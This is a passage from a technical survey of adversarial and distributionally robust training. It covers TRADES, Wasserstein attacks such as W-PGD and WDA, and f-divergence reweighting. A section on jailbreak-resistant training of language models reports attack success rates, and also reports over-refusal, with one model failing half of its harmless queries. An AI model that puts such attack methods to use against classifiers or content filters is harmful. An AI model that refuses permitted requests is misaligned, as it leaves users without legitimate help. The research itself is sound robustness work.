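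A natural version of TRADES for regression replaces the divergence with the squared change in the prediction, which is twice the divergence if the model outputs a Gaussian with unit variance. The model $\hat y=x$ has a clean risk of 1 on the four examples, and a move of 0.5 changes every prediction by 0.5, so with $\beta=1$ the objective is $1+0.25=1.25$. The penalty is the same for all four examples, so unlike PGD training, TRADES does not amplify the fourth example's large residual, which matters if the label 6 is a typing error. For a linear model the penalty is $\beta\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$, which is the ridge regression penalty when the budget is Euclidean. It lowers the best slope for the four examples from 1.27 to 1.23.

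TRADES still gives a bound on the error under shifted data, because a perturbed input is misclassified only if the model was already wrong on the clean input or the perturbation changed its prediction. For every distribution in the infinity-Wasserstein ball, the error is therefore at most the clean error plus the share of examples whose prediction can change within $\varepsilon$. The smooth TRADES loss does not bound the worst-case cross-entropy in the same way. With two classes, a perturbation that drives the true label's probability from one half towards zero sends the cross-entropy to infinity, while the divergence above stays below $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

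MART, another 2019 method, multiplies the divergence by one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label of the clean input. The weight is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.6 when it is 0.4, so the penalty falls mainly on examples that are already difficult for the model. The other loss term is a boosted cross-entropy (BCE), which also penalizes a high probability on the most likely wrong label.

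### The unified framework

Bui and colleagues give all of these losses a distributional form by enlarging the data space. They replace each example $(x,y)$ with the triple $(x,x,y)$ and let the adversary move only the first copy of the input. The ground cost between $(x,x,y)$ and $(x',x'',y')$ is

$$c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')+\infty\cdot c_{\mathcal X}(x,x'')+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

Any distribution at finite transport cost from the original leaves the clean inputs and labels unchanged, so each triple pairs a perturbed input with the clean input it came from. A coupling in the old space therefore becomes a distribution in the new one. In the swap example, the triples $(0,0,y)$ and $(1,1,y)$ become $(1,0,y)$ and $(0,1,y)$, which is a different dataset.

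The modeller then chooses a risk function $g_\theta(x',x,y)$ on triples:

| Method | Risk function |
|---|---|
| PGD training | $\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x'),y)$ |
| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h_\theta(x'),h_\theta(x))$ |
| MART | $\mathrm{BCE}(h_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,(1-[h_\theta(x)]_y)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h_\theta(x'),h_\theta(x))$ |

This version of PGD training includes a clean loss, which the objective of Madry and colleagues does not have. MART fits the framework only after a change to how it chooses adversarial inputs. The published method searches for the input with the highest cross-entropy, but a min-max problem needs the input that maximizes the risk function itself. Bui and colleagues maximize the risk function instead, as they state in a footnote.

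Their theorem uses a hard cost that equals the distance $c_{\mathcal X}$ inside the $\varepsilon$-ball and is infinite outside. With a radius of $\varepsilon$, the DRO problem is the ordinary pointwise problem for each risk function. Every allowed move has a transport cost of at most $\varepsilon$, so the average cost is also at most $\varepsilon$. The average constraint therefore never restricts the adversary, and a multiplier of zero is optimal. In the regression with a budget of 0.5 and the squared loss at the perturbed input as the risk function, the dual objective is exactly 1.75 at every multiplier up to 0.5 and rises to 1.94 at a multiplier of 1.

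### Softening the edge of the ball

A multiplier of zero leaves nothing to learn, so Bui and colleagues soften the cost:

$$\hat c(x,x')=\begin{cases}c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')&\text{if }c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')<\varepsilon,\\ \varepsilon+\big(c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)/\tau&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The adversary may now leave the ball, but with a penalty that rises steeply when $\tau$ is small. Since $\hat c$ never exceeds the hard cost, the softened adversary is at least as strong as the hard one at the same radius, and for some losses it is far stronger. The penalty grows only linearly outside the ball, so the worst-case risk in the four-example regression is infinite, as it was for Wasserstein balls of order below 2. This doesn't happen with images because pixel values are bounded.

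Each training step has three parts:

1. Start from a random point in the ball and alternate two moves: a step that raises $g_\theta$, and a step back towards the clean input whose size is proportional to the multiplier $\lambda$. Nothing projects the point onto the ball.
2. Raise $\lambda$ if the average cost over the batch exceeds $\varepsilon$, and lower it otherwise.
3. Update $\theta$ by gradient descent on the perturbed and clean inputs.

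Sinha and colleagues fix the multiplier, so their search handles each example separately. Here the examples in a batch share a budget through $\lambda$, and those near a decision boundary can move further while others do not move. Bui and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. By the end of training, 78 percent of pixel changes were slightly larger than $\varepsilon$, and none exceeded $1.1\varepsilon$.

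### Measured gains

The next table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, in percent. The method in the last row adds adversarial perturbation of the network's weights to PGD training.

| Base method | Network | Clean, hard ball | Clean, softened | AutoAttack, hard ball | AutoAttack, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | ResNet-18 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
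| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 80.8 | 84.4 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| MART | ResNet-18 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.93 | 84.60 | 52.12 | 52.98 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.70 | 84.93 | 53.82 | 54.45 |
| Weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.57 | 85.51 | 53.91 | 54.40 |

The softened cost improved accuracy in every row, by 0.8 to 2.3 points on the smaller network and by 0.5 to 0.9 on the larger one. The AutoAttack figures for ResNet-18 come from 1,000 test images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points. The larger network's figures come from the full test set, so its smaller gains are more reliable.

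The gains were much larger on MNIST. After training with a budget of 0.3, standard PGD training had 6.8 percent accuracy against PGD attacks of size 0.375, while the softened version had 79.2 percent. For TRADES, accuracy rose from 5.8 to 95.1 percent. The evaluation at larger budgets used only PGD attacks. Under AutoAttack at the training budget, the gains on MNIST were between 1 and 2 percentage points, so a stronger attack might also shrink the gaps at larger budgets.

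The best figure in the table, 54 percent, was not a record even in 2022, when RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, listed 56.17 percent for a method combining TRADES with weight perturbation. By 2024 its leading entries had passed 70 percent at the same perturbation budget, using much larger networks and millions of generated training images. The table's best result is therefore low by the standards of 2025 and 2026, and the softened cost is a small improvement on a given training recipe.

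### Averaging over the ball instead of maximizing

Another group of methods keeps the hard ball but softens the maximum inside it. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) let the adversary choose a distribution $p$ of perturbations for each example, because they worry that a model trained against one attack may overfit to it and fail against other attacks of the same size.

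Allowing a distribution changes nothing by itself. This is the adversary of Pydi and Jog's Markov kernels, and its best choice is to put all the mass on a worst point. Dong and colleagues therefore add the entropy of $p$ to the adversary's objective, with a weight that we write $\eta$. If the adversary may choose any density on the ball, the best one is proportional to $\exp(\ell/\eta)$ and the inner problem has the value

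$$\eta\log\int_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\exp\!\big(\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)/\eta\big)\,d\delta.$$

In practice they use a simpler family, drawing a Gaussian vector, squashing each coordinate into the ball with a tanh function, and learning the means and standard deviations by gradient ascent. If each step averages $k$ random draws, training takes about $k$ times as long as PGD training, so they also train a neural network that outputs the distribution for any given image. The learned perturbations were about as damaging as PGD's and more varied. Over 100 test images, the average Euclidean distance between perturbations of the same image was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts.

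Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, reach the same objective from the DRO side. They start with the worst risk over the infinity-Wasserstein ball and penalize the coupling for departing from a reference plan that spreads each example uniformly over its $\varepsilon$-ball. The penalty is $\eta$ times an f-divergence. Strong duality splits the problem into one small problem per example, and with the Kullback-Leibler divergence its value is

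$$\eta\log\mathbb E_{x'}\big[\exp\!\big(\ell(\theta;x',y)/\eta\big)\big],\qquad x'\text{ uniform on the ball around }x.$$

This differs from the entropy formula of Dong and colleagues by $\eta$ times the logarithm of the ball's volume, which does not depend on $\theta$. The two methods therefore have the same ideal objective and differ in how they approximate it.

Another choice of divergence gives the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the ball. In the four-example regression with a budget of 0.5, the average is 1.08 over each whole interval, 1.38 over the worst half and 1.67 over the worst tenth. It approaches the pointwise value of 1.75 as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

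The gradient of the regularized problem can be estimated from random points in the ball, so training does not depend on finding the worst one. Wang and colleagues prove near-optimal convergence rates without the small-radius condition of Sinha and colleagues. When $\eta$ is small, however, a tiny part of the ball dominates the average of $\exp(\ell/\eta)$, and random draws in thousands of dimensions will seldom land there. When $\eta$ is large, the method approaches training with random noise, which recovered very little accuracy in the experiments of Tao and colleagues.

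### Explanation or relabelling

The unified framework can take any function of a perturbed input, a clean input and a label, and use the triple construction and the hard cost to turn its pointwise maximum into a DRO problem. Because the framework is this general, it gives no reason to prefer TRADES to PGD training, or either of them to an untested loss. The derivations explain no more about why these methods work than the original formulas do.

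Wasserstein formulations have been more useful as a source of algorithms. The shared multiplier and the softened ball came directly from the dual problem. Bui and colleagues tested whether the softened method improved robustness only because it trains with larger perturbations. Its perturbations averaged 0.034 in size, compared with a budget of 0.031. PGD training with a budget of 0.034 raised robust accuracy by an average of 0.75 points across six attack sizes, while the softened method raised it by 3.08. PGD training with a budget of 0.037 brought no gain.

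The gain may not come from distributional robustness. Bui and colleagues suggest that the flexible boundary helps the inner search reach a better local optimum, which would be an improvement in optimization. Their attacks all gave each image its own budget, so the results don't show whether the models resist an adversary who can divide a shared budget unevenly across images.

The φ-divergence derivation makes testable predictions when both the budget $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are small. If $\eta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, training has the same gradient-norm penalty as adversarial training. If $\eta$ is much larger, the extra term for the entropy version is $\varepsilon^2/(2\eta)$ times the variance of the loss's slope over random directions. In that case, the attacker's best direction matters less than how much the slope varies across all directions.

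### Distributional training of language models

In 2026 two groups developed distributional versions of adversarial training for language models. Both build on continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the numerical vectors that represent the words of a harmful request and trains the model to refuse anyway. Searching over these vectors takes far less computation than searching over words.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the inner search alone and change how training averages its results. Earlier methods give every example equal weight. Their method, WARDEN, takes the worst reweighting of the examples within a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $r$. If example $i$ has adversarial loss $L_i$, the objective is

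$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\!\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a penalty weight added for numerical stability. A small $\lambda$ concentrates training on the examples with the highest losses, and a large one approaches the plain average. WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ along with the model or recomputes it at every step.

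This adversary can both move and reweight examples. In the four-example regression, moving the inputs by 0.5 alone gives a risk of 1.75, and doubling the weight of the fourth example alone gives 2. Doing both gives $0.5\times6.25+0.5\times0.25=3.25$, the worst case for $r\approx0.144$ if we ignore $\kappa$.

They tested WARDEN on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 40 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The table compares two existing continuous training methods, CAT and CAPO, with their reweighted versions, using the recomputed $\lambda$. All figures are percentages.

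| Model | Base method | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Harmless-query score, before | Harmless-query score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama2-7B | CAT | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

The largest clean gain is on Mistral with CAPO, where the base method left the most room for improvement. On Zephyr, the reweighted model failed on more than half of the harmless queries, so part of its robustness probably comes from refusing too much. Zhang and colleagues name Llama3-8B as the main exception to their good results, because the version with a learned $\lambda$ cut attack success to zero but also cut the harmless-query score to 65 percent, which is still higher than Zephyr's. With only 40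 requests, the smaller differences in the table amount to a few requests per attack.

The method of setting $\lambda$ strongly affected robustness. On Mistral with CAPO, average attack success was 53.6 percent with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, which was worse than no reweighting. It fell to 36.9 percent when the model learned $\lambda$ starting from 5, and to 20.6 percent when each step recomputed it. The best radius was about 0.1, and larger ones made the model less robust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that aggressive reweighting puts too much emphasis on a few examples. They also warn that reweighting known examples does not guarantee robustness to attacks unlike any in the training data.

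*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap in coverage. Its "distributional" training changes the nominal distribution and has no ambiguity set around the data. It replaces a fixed list of harmful requests with varied requests drawn from a generative language model, then applies continuous adversarial training to them. The method sets the perturbation budget to infinity and limits the adversary only by its number of search steps, so there is no ball around each example either.

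They prove that if the loss stays between $-M$ and $M$ and the generator is within average total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the true distribution of requests, the two adversarial risks differ by at most $2M\epsilon$. Nobody can measure $\epsilon$, because the true distribution is unknown. Total variation also treats near-identical sentences as entirely different, so the distance between a generator and real text may be close to 1, where the bound is uninformative.

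The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They measured how many of 100 harmful behaviours at least one of five attacks could elicit. For Llama3-8B the count was 36 with the new method, 77 with the best earlier one and 88 with CAT. For Qwen2.5-14B it was 18 with the new method and 75 with the best earlier one. Most of this gap comes from a single attack, whose prompts come from the same kind of generator as the training data. On Llama3-8B that attack succeeded 32 percent of the time against the new method and 88 percent against CAT, while the success rates of the other four attacks differed by at most 5 points between the two methods.

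The new method also makes models refuse more. On XSTest, a set of prompts that checks for exaggerated refusals, Llama3-8B's compliance fell from 66 percent before training to 46 percent, the same as with CAT. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance fell from 75 to 46 percent, compared with 54 percent with CAT.

Further tests separated the effect of the generated requests from that of the inner maximization. Raising the number of generated requests per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the strongest attack's success rate on Llama3-8B from 54 to 22 percent. Training on the generated requests without inner maximization left 88 of the 100 behaviours vulnerable to at least one attack, the same number as CAT.

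## Distribution-wide attacks on neural networks

Bui and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget shared across each batch of images but tested with a separate budget for each image. According to *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), researchers commonly justified a training method with a Wasserstein ball and then evaluated it with pointwise attacks like these. Bai, Jiang and colleagues built what they believe was the first attack to share one budget across a whole test set.

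The attacker knows the network and sees every test image in advance. It may alter the images however it likes, provided that the altered test set stays within $p$-Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the original $\hat P$. Labels cannot change. The lowest accuracy it can cause is

$$A_\delta=\inf_{Q:\;W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\delta}\ Q(\text{the network's prediction is correct}).$$

At $p=\infty$ this is ordinary adversarial accuracy. At a finite order it can only be lower, because the ball is larger.

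### The first-order attack

For a small radius, the worst risk is roughly the ordinary risk plus $\delta$ times a norm of the input gradients, as the section on average budgets explained. Bai and colleagues use the same expansion to find the distribution that causes it. Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the loss gradient at image $i$, and let $\frac1p+\frac1q=1$. The sensitivity of the risk to the radius is

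$$\Upsilon=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},$$

and, to first order, the worst distribution moves image $i$ by

$$t_i=\delta\left(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}$$

in the direction that raises its loss fastest. These moves use exactly the whole budget: since $p(q-1)=q$, the average of $t_i^p$ is $\delta^p$. At $p=2$, an image with twice the gradient moves twice as far.

In the four-example regression, the gradients have sizes 0, 0, 0 and 4, so $\Upsilon=2$ at $p=2$. With a radius of 0.5, the fourth input moves by $0.5\times4/2=1$ and the others do not move. This is the exact worst case found earlier, with a risk of 2.25.

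A neural network's gradient changes as the images move, so the full attack, called W-PGD, takes many small steps:

1. Compute the loss gradient at every current test image, and $\Upsilon$ from all of them.
2. Move image $i$ by $\alpha(g_i/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$ in its steepest direction, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Compute $d$, the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distance between each image and its original. If $d$ exceeds $\delta$, multiply every displacement by $\delta/d$.

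Strictly, $d$ should be the Wasserstein distance between the two test sets, but computing it requires finding the best matching between altered and original images. Bai and colleagues found this too slow, so they pair each image with its own altered copy. This pairing can only overestimate the distance, so the altered test set remains in the ball.

At $p=\infty$ we have $q=1$, so the exponent in step 2 is zero and every image with a nonzero gradient takes a step of the same length. The constraint also separates into one limit per image, so each image can be projected separately. With the max norm, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, and the method becomes the fast gradient sign method with one step and PGD with several.

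The attacker also needs a loss to maximize. AutoAttack uses cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which for a correctly classified image is

$$-\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the network's three highest scores. Both losses keep rising after an image is misclassified. This does no harm when each image has its own budget, but with a shared budget it diverts movement from images that the network still gets right. Bai and colleagues therefore set the DLR loss to zero on misclassified images and call the result ReDLR.

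### Accuracy of robust networks under a shared budget

The experiments used networks from RobustBench and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 60 networks available for the max norm and 20 for the Euclidean norm. W-PGD took 50 steps. The table gives average accuracies in percent, with $p=2$ for the shared budget.

| Norm and budget | AutoAttack, separate budgets | W-PGD, cross-entropy | W-PGD, DLR | W-PGD, ReDLR |
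|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm, 8/255 | 57.7 | 61.3 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 78.7 | 61.7 |

An attacker with a shared budget could always copy the pointwise attack, so the accuracies of 61.3 and 79.0 percent in the first row show that W-PGD fails with those losses. With ReDLR, accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower than under AutoAttack.

The size of the drop varied widely. Here are five of the max-norm networks, under their RobustBench labels.

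| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | W-PGD, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang2023Better, WRN-70-16 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 55.2 |
| Gowal2021Improving, 70-16 | 88.7 | 66.1 | 59.3 |
| Sehwag2021Proxy, ResNest152 | 87.2 | 62.8 | 56.7 |
| Zhang2019Theoretically (TRADES) | 84.9 | 53.1 | 40.1 |
| Chen2020Adversarial | 86.0 | 51.6 | 29.7 |

The first network had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, but the second beat it by four points under the shared budget. The last network lost 22 points, while the third lost only 6. Some of this variation may arise because W-PGD works better on some networks than on others.

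### Fine-tuning against the shared budget

The same researchers turned the attack into a training method in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*. The method keeps the two terms of TRADES, a clean loss and a penalty on the change in the prediction, but replaces the pointwise adversary in the second term with a 2-Wasserstein one. The adversary maximizes ReDLR, while the weight updates use cross-entropy because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and gives no gradient to correct them.

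Training works on small batches, while $\Upsilon$ and the budget belong to the whole training set. The method estimates $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training images before each update and gives batch $B$ the radius

$$\delta_B=\delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ is the sensitivity of that batch alone. For a fixed network and equal batches, the average of $\Upsilon_B^2$ is $\Upsilon^2$, so the average of $\delta_B^2$ is $\delta^2$ and the batch attacks together respect the overall budget. The batch version was weaker than the full attack, leaving accuracy up to 7 points higher on the five networks they tried.

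Training a network this way from scratch would give up control over its pointwise robustness, so they instead fine-tuned five robust networks for at most 20 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images, after randomizing the last layer or adding a little noise to all the weights. The table gives each network's best result among several configurations, with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The change in points is in brackets.

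| Starting network | Extra data in its original training | Clean | Separate budgets | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang et al. 2019 | none | 83.7 (−1.2) | 60.0 (+2.9) | 50.5 (+7.5) |
| Chen and Lee 2024 | none | 85.4 (−1.1) | 62.1 (+2.0) | 53.4 (+9.7) |
| Gowal et al. 2020 | external images | 85.9 (−3.6) | 63.4 (−3.1) | 52.1 (+1.2) |
| Cui et al. 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 88.9 (−3.3) | 68.7 (−2.2) | 58.0 (+4.9) |
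| Wang et al. 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 91.5 (−1.0) | 69.2 (−1.4) | 55.9 (+3.8) |

All five networks gained accuracy under the shared budget and lost some on clean images. The two trained only on CIFAR-10 also became more robust pointwise, while the three trained on extra data lost 1.4 to 3.1 points of pointwise robustness. Retraining those three on 40,000 original images may have undone some of the benefit of the extra data. The paper suggests training from scratch against both kinds of adversary as a remedy, but leaves this computationally demanding experiment to future work.

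Both robust accuracies come from 20-step gradient attacks, which are weaker than AutoAttack. Before fine-tuning, the first network scored 57.1 percent under the 20-step attack and 53.1 percent under AutoAttack, a gap larger than any of the pointwise changes in the table. The shared-budget gains are larger, but the test used the same attack as the training.

### Loss and error can disagree

ReDLR fixes one way in which an attacker wastes a shared budget, which arises because the attacker maximizes a loss while the evaluation counts errors. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has margins of −2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3 on four examples, where an example's margin is its signed distance from the decision boundary, positive if the classifier is right. The cross-entropy at margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and moving an example by $t$ lowers its margin by $t$. As above, $p=2$, so with a radius of 0.25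 the squared moves can sum to at most $4\times0.25^2=0.25$. An example that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

| Attacker | Moves of the four examples | Average cross-entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Separate budgets of 0.25 | 0.25 each | 0.93 | 25% |
| Shared, maximizing cross-entropy | 0.41, 0.21, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.95 | 25% |
| Shared, maximizing a rectified margin loss | 0, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.88 | 25% |
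| Shared, counting errors | 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.89 | 75% |

The attacker that maximizes cross-entropy uses two thirds of its budget on the first example, where the loss is steepest, even though that example is already misclassified. The rectified loss is minus the margin if the classifier is right and zero otherwise, so an attacker that maximizes it leaves the first example alone. But this loss has the same slope at the other three examples, so the attacker uses a third of the budget on the last one, which is far out of reach, and moves the second to just short of the boundary. The attacker that maximizes the number of errors moves the two nearest examples exactly to the boundary, using a budget of $0.09+0.16=0.25$.

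The mismatch also affects a fast estimate of robust accuracy that Bai and colleagues propose, which takes at most 1.5 seconds per hundred images, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. Let $C$ and $W$ be the average losses on correctly classified and misclassified images. If turning a correct prediction into a wrong one raises the loss by about $W-C$, then a rise of $\delta\Upsilon$ in the average loss can lower accuracy by at most $\delta\Upsilon/(W-C)$. But an image next to the boundary needs only a tiny rise in loss to cross it. In the example, the worst rise in cross-entropy is 0.14 and $W-C$ is 1.75, so the estimated maximum drop is 8 points, while the true drop is 50.

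Their theorem states the estimate only for vanishingly small radii, and it assumes that no allowed attack shifts the correctly classified images, taken as a group, by a distance comparable to $\delta$. Any attack that moves each of these images by $\delta/2$ without changing a prediction violates that assumption, so the support for the estimate is experimental. The estimate worked for most RobustBench networks at small budgets, but at 8/255 some estimated lower bounds were higher than the network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

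*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that ranking classifiers by worst-case loss agrees with ranking them by worst-case error, for every dataset and radius, only if the loss takes one value on all correct predictions for a label and a higher value on all wrong ones, with the same gap for every label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition because it assigns different losses to confident and hesitant correct predictions. Neither does any other loss commonly used to train classifiers by gradient descent.

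A classifier with a lower worst-case cross-entropy can have a much higher worst-case error. Suppose all the data sit at one point with one label, and the attacker has radius $\varepsilon$ and order $p=2$. One classifier gives the true label a probability of 99.9 percent everywhere except at a single point $1.05\varepsilon$ away, where it gives 49 percent. The attacker can move 90 percent of the mass there, so the worst error is 90 percent, but the worst cross-entropy is only 0.64. A second classifier gives the true label 51 percent everywhere. It makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is 0.67, which is worse than the first classifier's. The paper's theorem extends this construction to errors arbitrarily close to 100 percent, at every positive radius and every order from 1 to infinity.

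The proof allows classifiers with arbitrary jumps, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. The paper compares one CIFAR-10 network with eight others and points to one pair that the two criteria ranked in opposite orders.

### An attack that counts errors

The paper's own attack, WDA, uses gradients only to find candidate points and then chooses among them by counting errors. For each correctly classified image, the search works as follows:

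1. Pick the labels with the highest scores after the true one: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet.
2. For each rival label, take up to 16 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ in the direction that raises its score relative to the true label's.
3. At the first misclassified point, bisect eight times between it and the previous point to get close to the boundary.
4. Keep the nearest misclassified point found for any rival.

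A linear program then determines how much of each image's probability to move to its candidate without exceeding the shared budget. When the objective is classification error, the solution is the greedy, nearest-first allocation described earlier for the 0-1 loss. Because the resulting distribution lies inside the ball, its measured accuracy is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, and a better search could find a lower value.

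The table compares WDA with W-PGD on five of the paper's 18 networks, using the max norm with a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. The figures are accuracies in percent. The pointwise column uses the minimum-margin attack, which gave accuracies within half a percentage point of AutoAttack's on the three networks for which the paper reports both.

| Network | Clean | Pointwise | W-PGD, $p=2$ | WDA, $p=2$ | WDA, $p=1$ |
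|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 93.7 | 73.8 | 58.7 | 42.6 | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 93.3 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 38.3 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 56.0 | 46.7 | 25.2 | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.5 | 27.9 | 14.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 25.7 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

At $p=2$, WDA with its own search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks. Part of the gain comes from the allocation alone. When the linear program chose among W-PGD candidates refined by bisection, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 46.7 to 31.4 percent. At $p=\infty$ there is nothing to allocate, and the minimum-margin attack and AutoAttack beat WDA's search.

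These results weaken the evidence for fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the Cui and Wang networks had 35.2 and 34.7 percent accuracy under WDA, compared with about 51 and 52 percent under W-PGD. Fine-tuning raised accuracy under W-PGD by 4 or 5 points, which is small compared with the gap of 16 to 18 points between the two attacks, and the gain could reflect resistance to W-PGD in particular.

### Realism of the shared budget

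A budget shared across thousands of images doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified, such as a photograph of a road sign. That attack is limited by whether someone notices the change to the image. The threat model fits better when the attacker sends many images and counts how many succeed, as when someone tries to get a large batch of banned pictures past a content filter. The attacker can then leave already misclassified images alone and give up on the hardest ones. Even then, the natural limit is how far each picture can change before it stops being useful, and no filter caps the mean squared change. The closest thing to such a cap is a monitor that checks the overall statistics of incoming images for drift. W-PGD also requires the network's weights and the complete batch before it alters the first image.

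The moves can also be as large as $4\varepsilon$ in WDA's search, or 32/255 on CIFAR-10, which allows every pixel to change by about an eighth of its full range. Changes that large are hard to call imperceptible, and it is less safe to assume that the original label still applies.

Bai and colleagues connect the threat model to performance on unseen data and to Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for not knowing the probabilities, rather than to a concrete attacker. On this reading, $A_\delta$ is the lowest accuracy on any dataset that has the same mix of labels as the test set and whose images differ from the test images by a limited average amount. Natural shifts aren't chosen to cause errors, so a network will usually score well above $A_\delta$ on a natural shift of the same size.

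The measurements are still informative without an attacker, because they depend on how far each image lies from the nearest error. As the section on average budgets showed, a shared budget has the same effect on a fixed classifier's error as a larger pointwise budget $t^*$. If $F(t)$ is the network's pointwise error at radius $t$, then for a large test set $t^*$ solves

$$\int_0^{t^*}t^p\,dF(t)=\delta^p.$$

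The value of $t^*$ differs from network to network. Measuring pointwise accuracy at many radii gives a tester the same information without assuming a shared budget, but measuring it at a single radius does not.

The Wang2023Better network illustrates this. Its accuracy falls from 93.3 percent on clean images to 89.7, 84.9 and 70.7 percent at pointwise budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Flipping all the images lost along the way costs at most

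$$0.035\times2^2+0.048\times4^2+0.142\times8^2\approx10$$

in units of $(1/255)^2$, while a shared budget of 8/255 at $p=2$ allows $8^2=64$. Five sixths of the budget is left, enough to flip another 21 percent of the test images at a distance of 16/255 each. The standard pointwise test at 8/255 gives no information about how many images lie between those two distances.

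## F-divergence balls and the reweighting of examples

A Wasserstein adversary moves examples. An f-divergence adversary leaves every example where it is and changes how much each one counts. The f-divergence ball of radius $\rho$ around the empirical distribution is

$$\{Q:\ D_f(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)\le\rho\}.$$

Every distribution in a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball around $\hat P_n$ is a list of weights on the training examples. To see why, suppose $Q$ gives probability $q>0$ to a point outside the sample, and temporarily let $\hat P_n$ give that point a small probability $\delta$. The point then adds $\delta f(q/\delta)$ to the divergence, which equals $q\,f(s)/s$ with $s=q/\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, $s$ grows without limit, and for these two divergences $f(s)/s$ does too, so the divergence is infinite. For total variation, $f(s)/s$ tends to one half, so the point's contribution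 stays finite and a ball can include distributions that give probability to new points. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, rule out new points for every $f$ by admitting only distributions that give zero probability to whatever has zero probability under the nominal distribution.

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ and $r_i$ the ratio of its new weight to its old weight of $1/n$. The worst risk is then the solution of a finite problem:

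$$\max_{r\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i)\le\rho,\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i=1.$$

### The dual and the variance formula

As with Wasserstein balls, duality replaces the search over distributions with a search over a few numbers. Let $\lambda$ be the price of a unit of divergence and $\eta$ the multiplier that keeps the weights summing to one. The worst risk equals

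$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\eta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda f^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\},\qquad f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}.$$

The adversary chooses each ratio $r_i$ in the sum separately to maximize $r_i(\ell_i-\eta)-\lambda f(r_i)$. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best ratio is proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)$, and solving for $\eta$ gives $\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)$. This is the WARDEN objective for language models without its stabilizing penalty.

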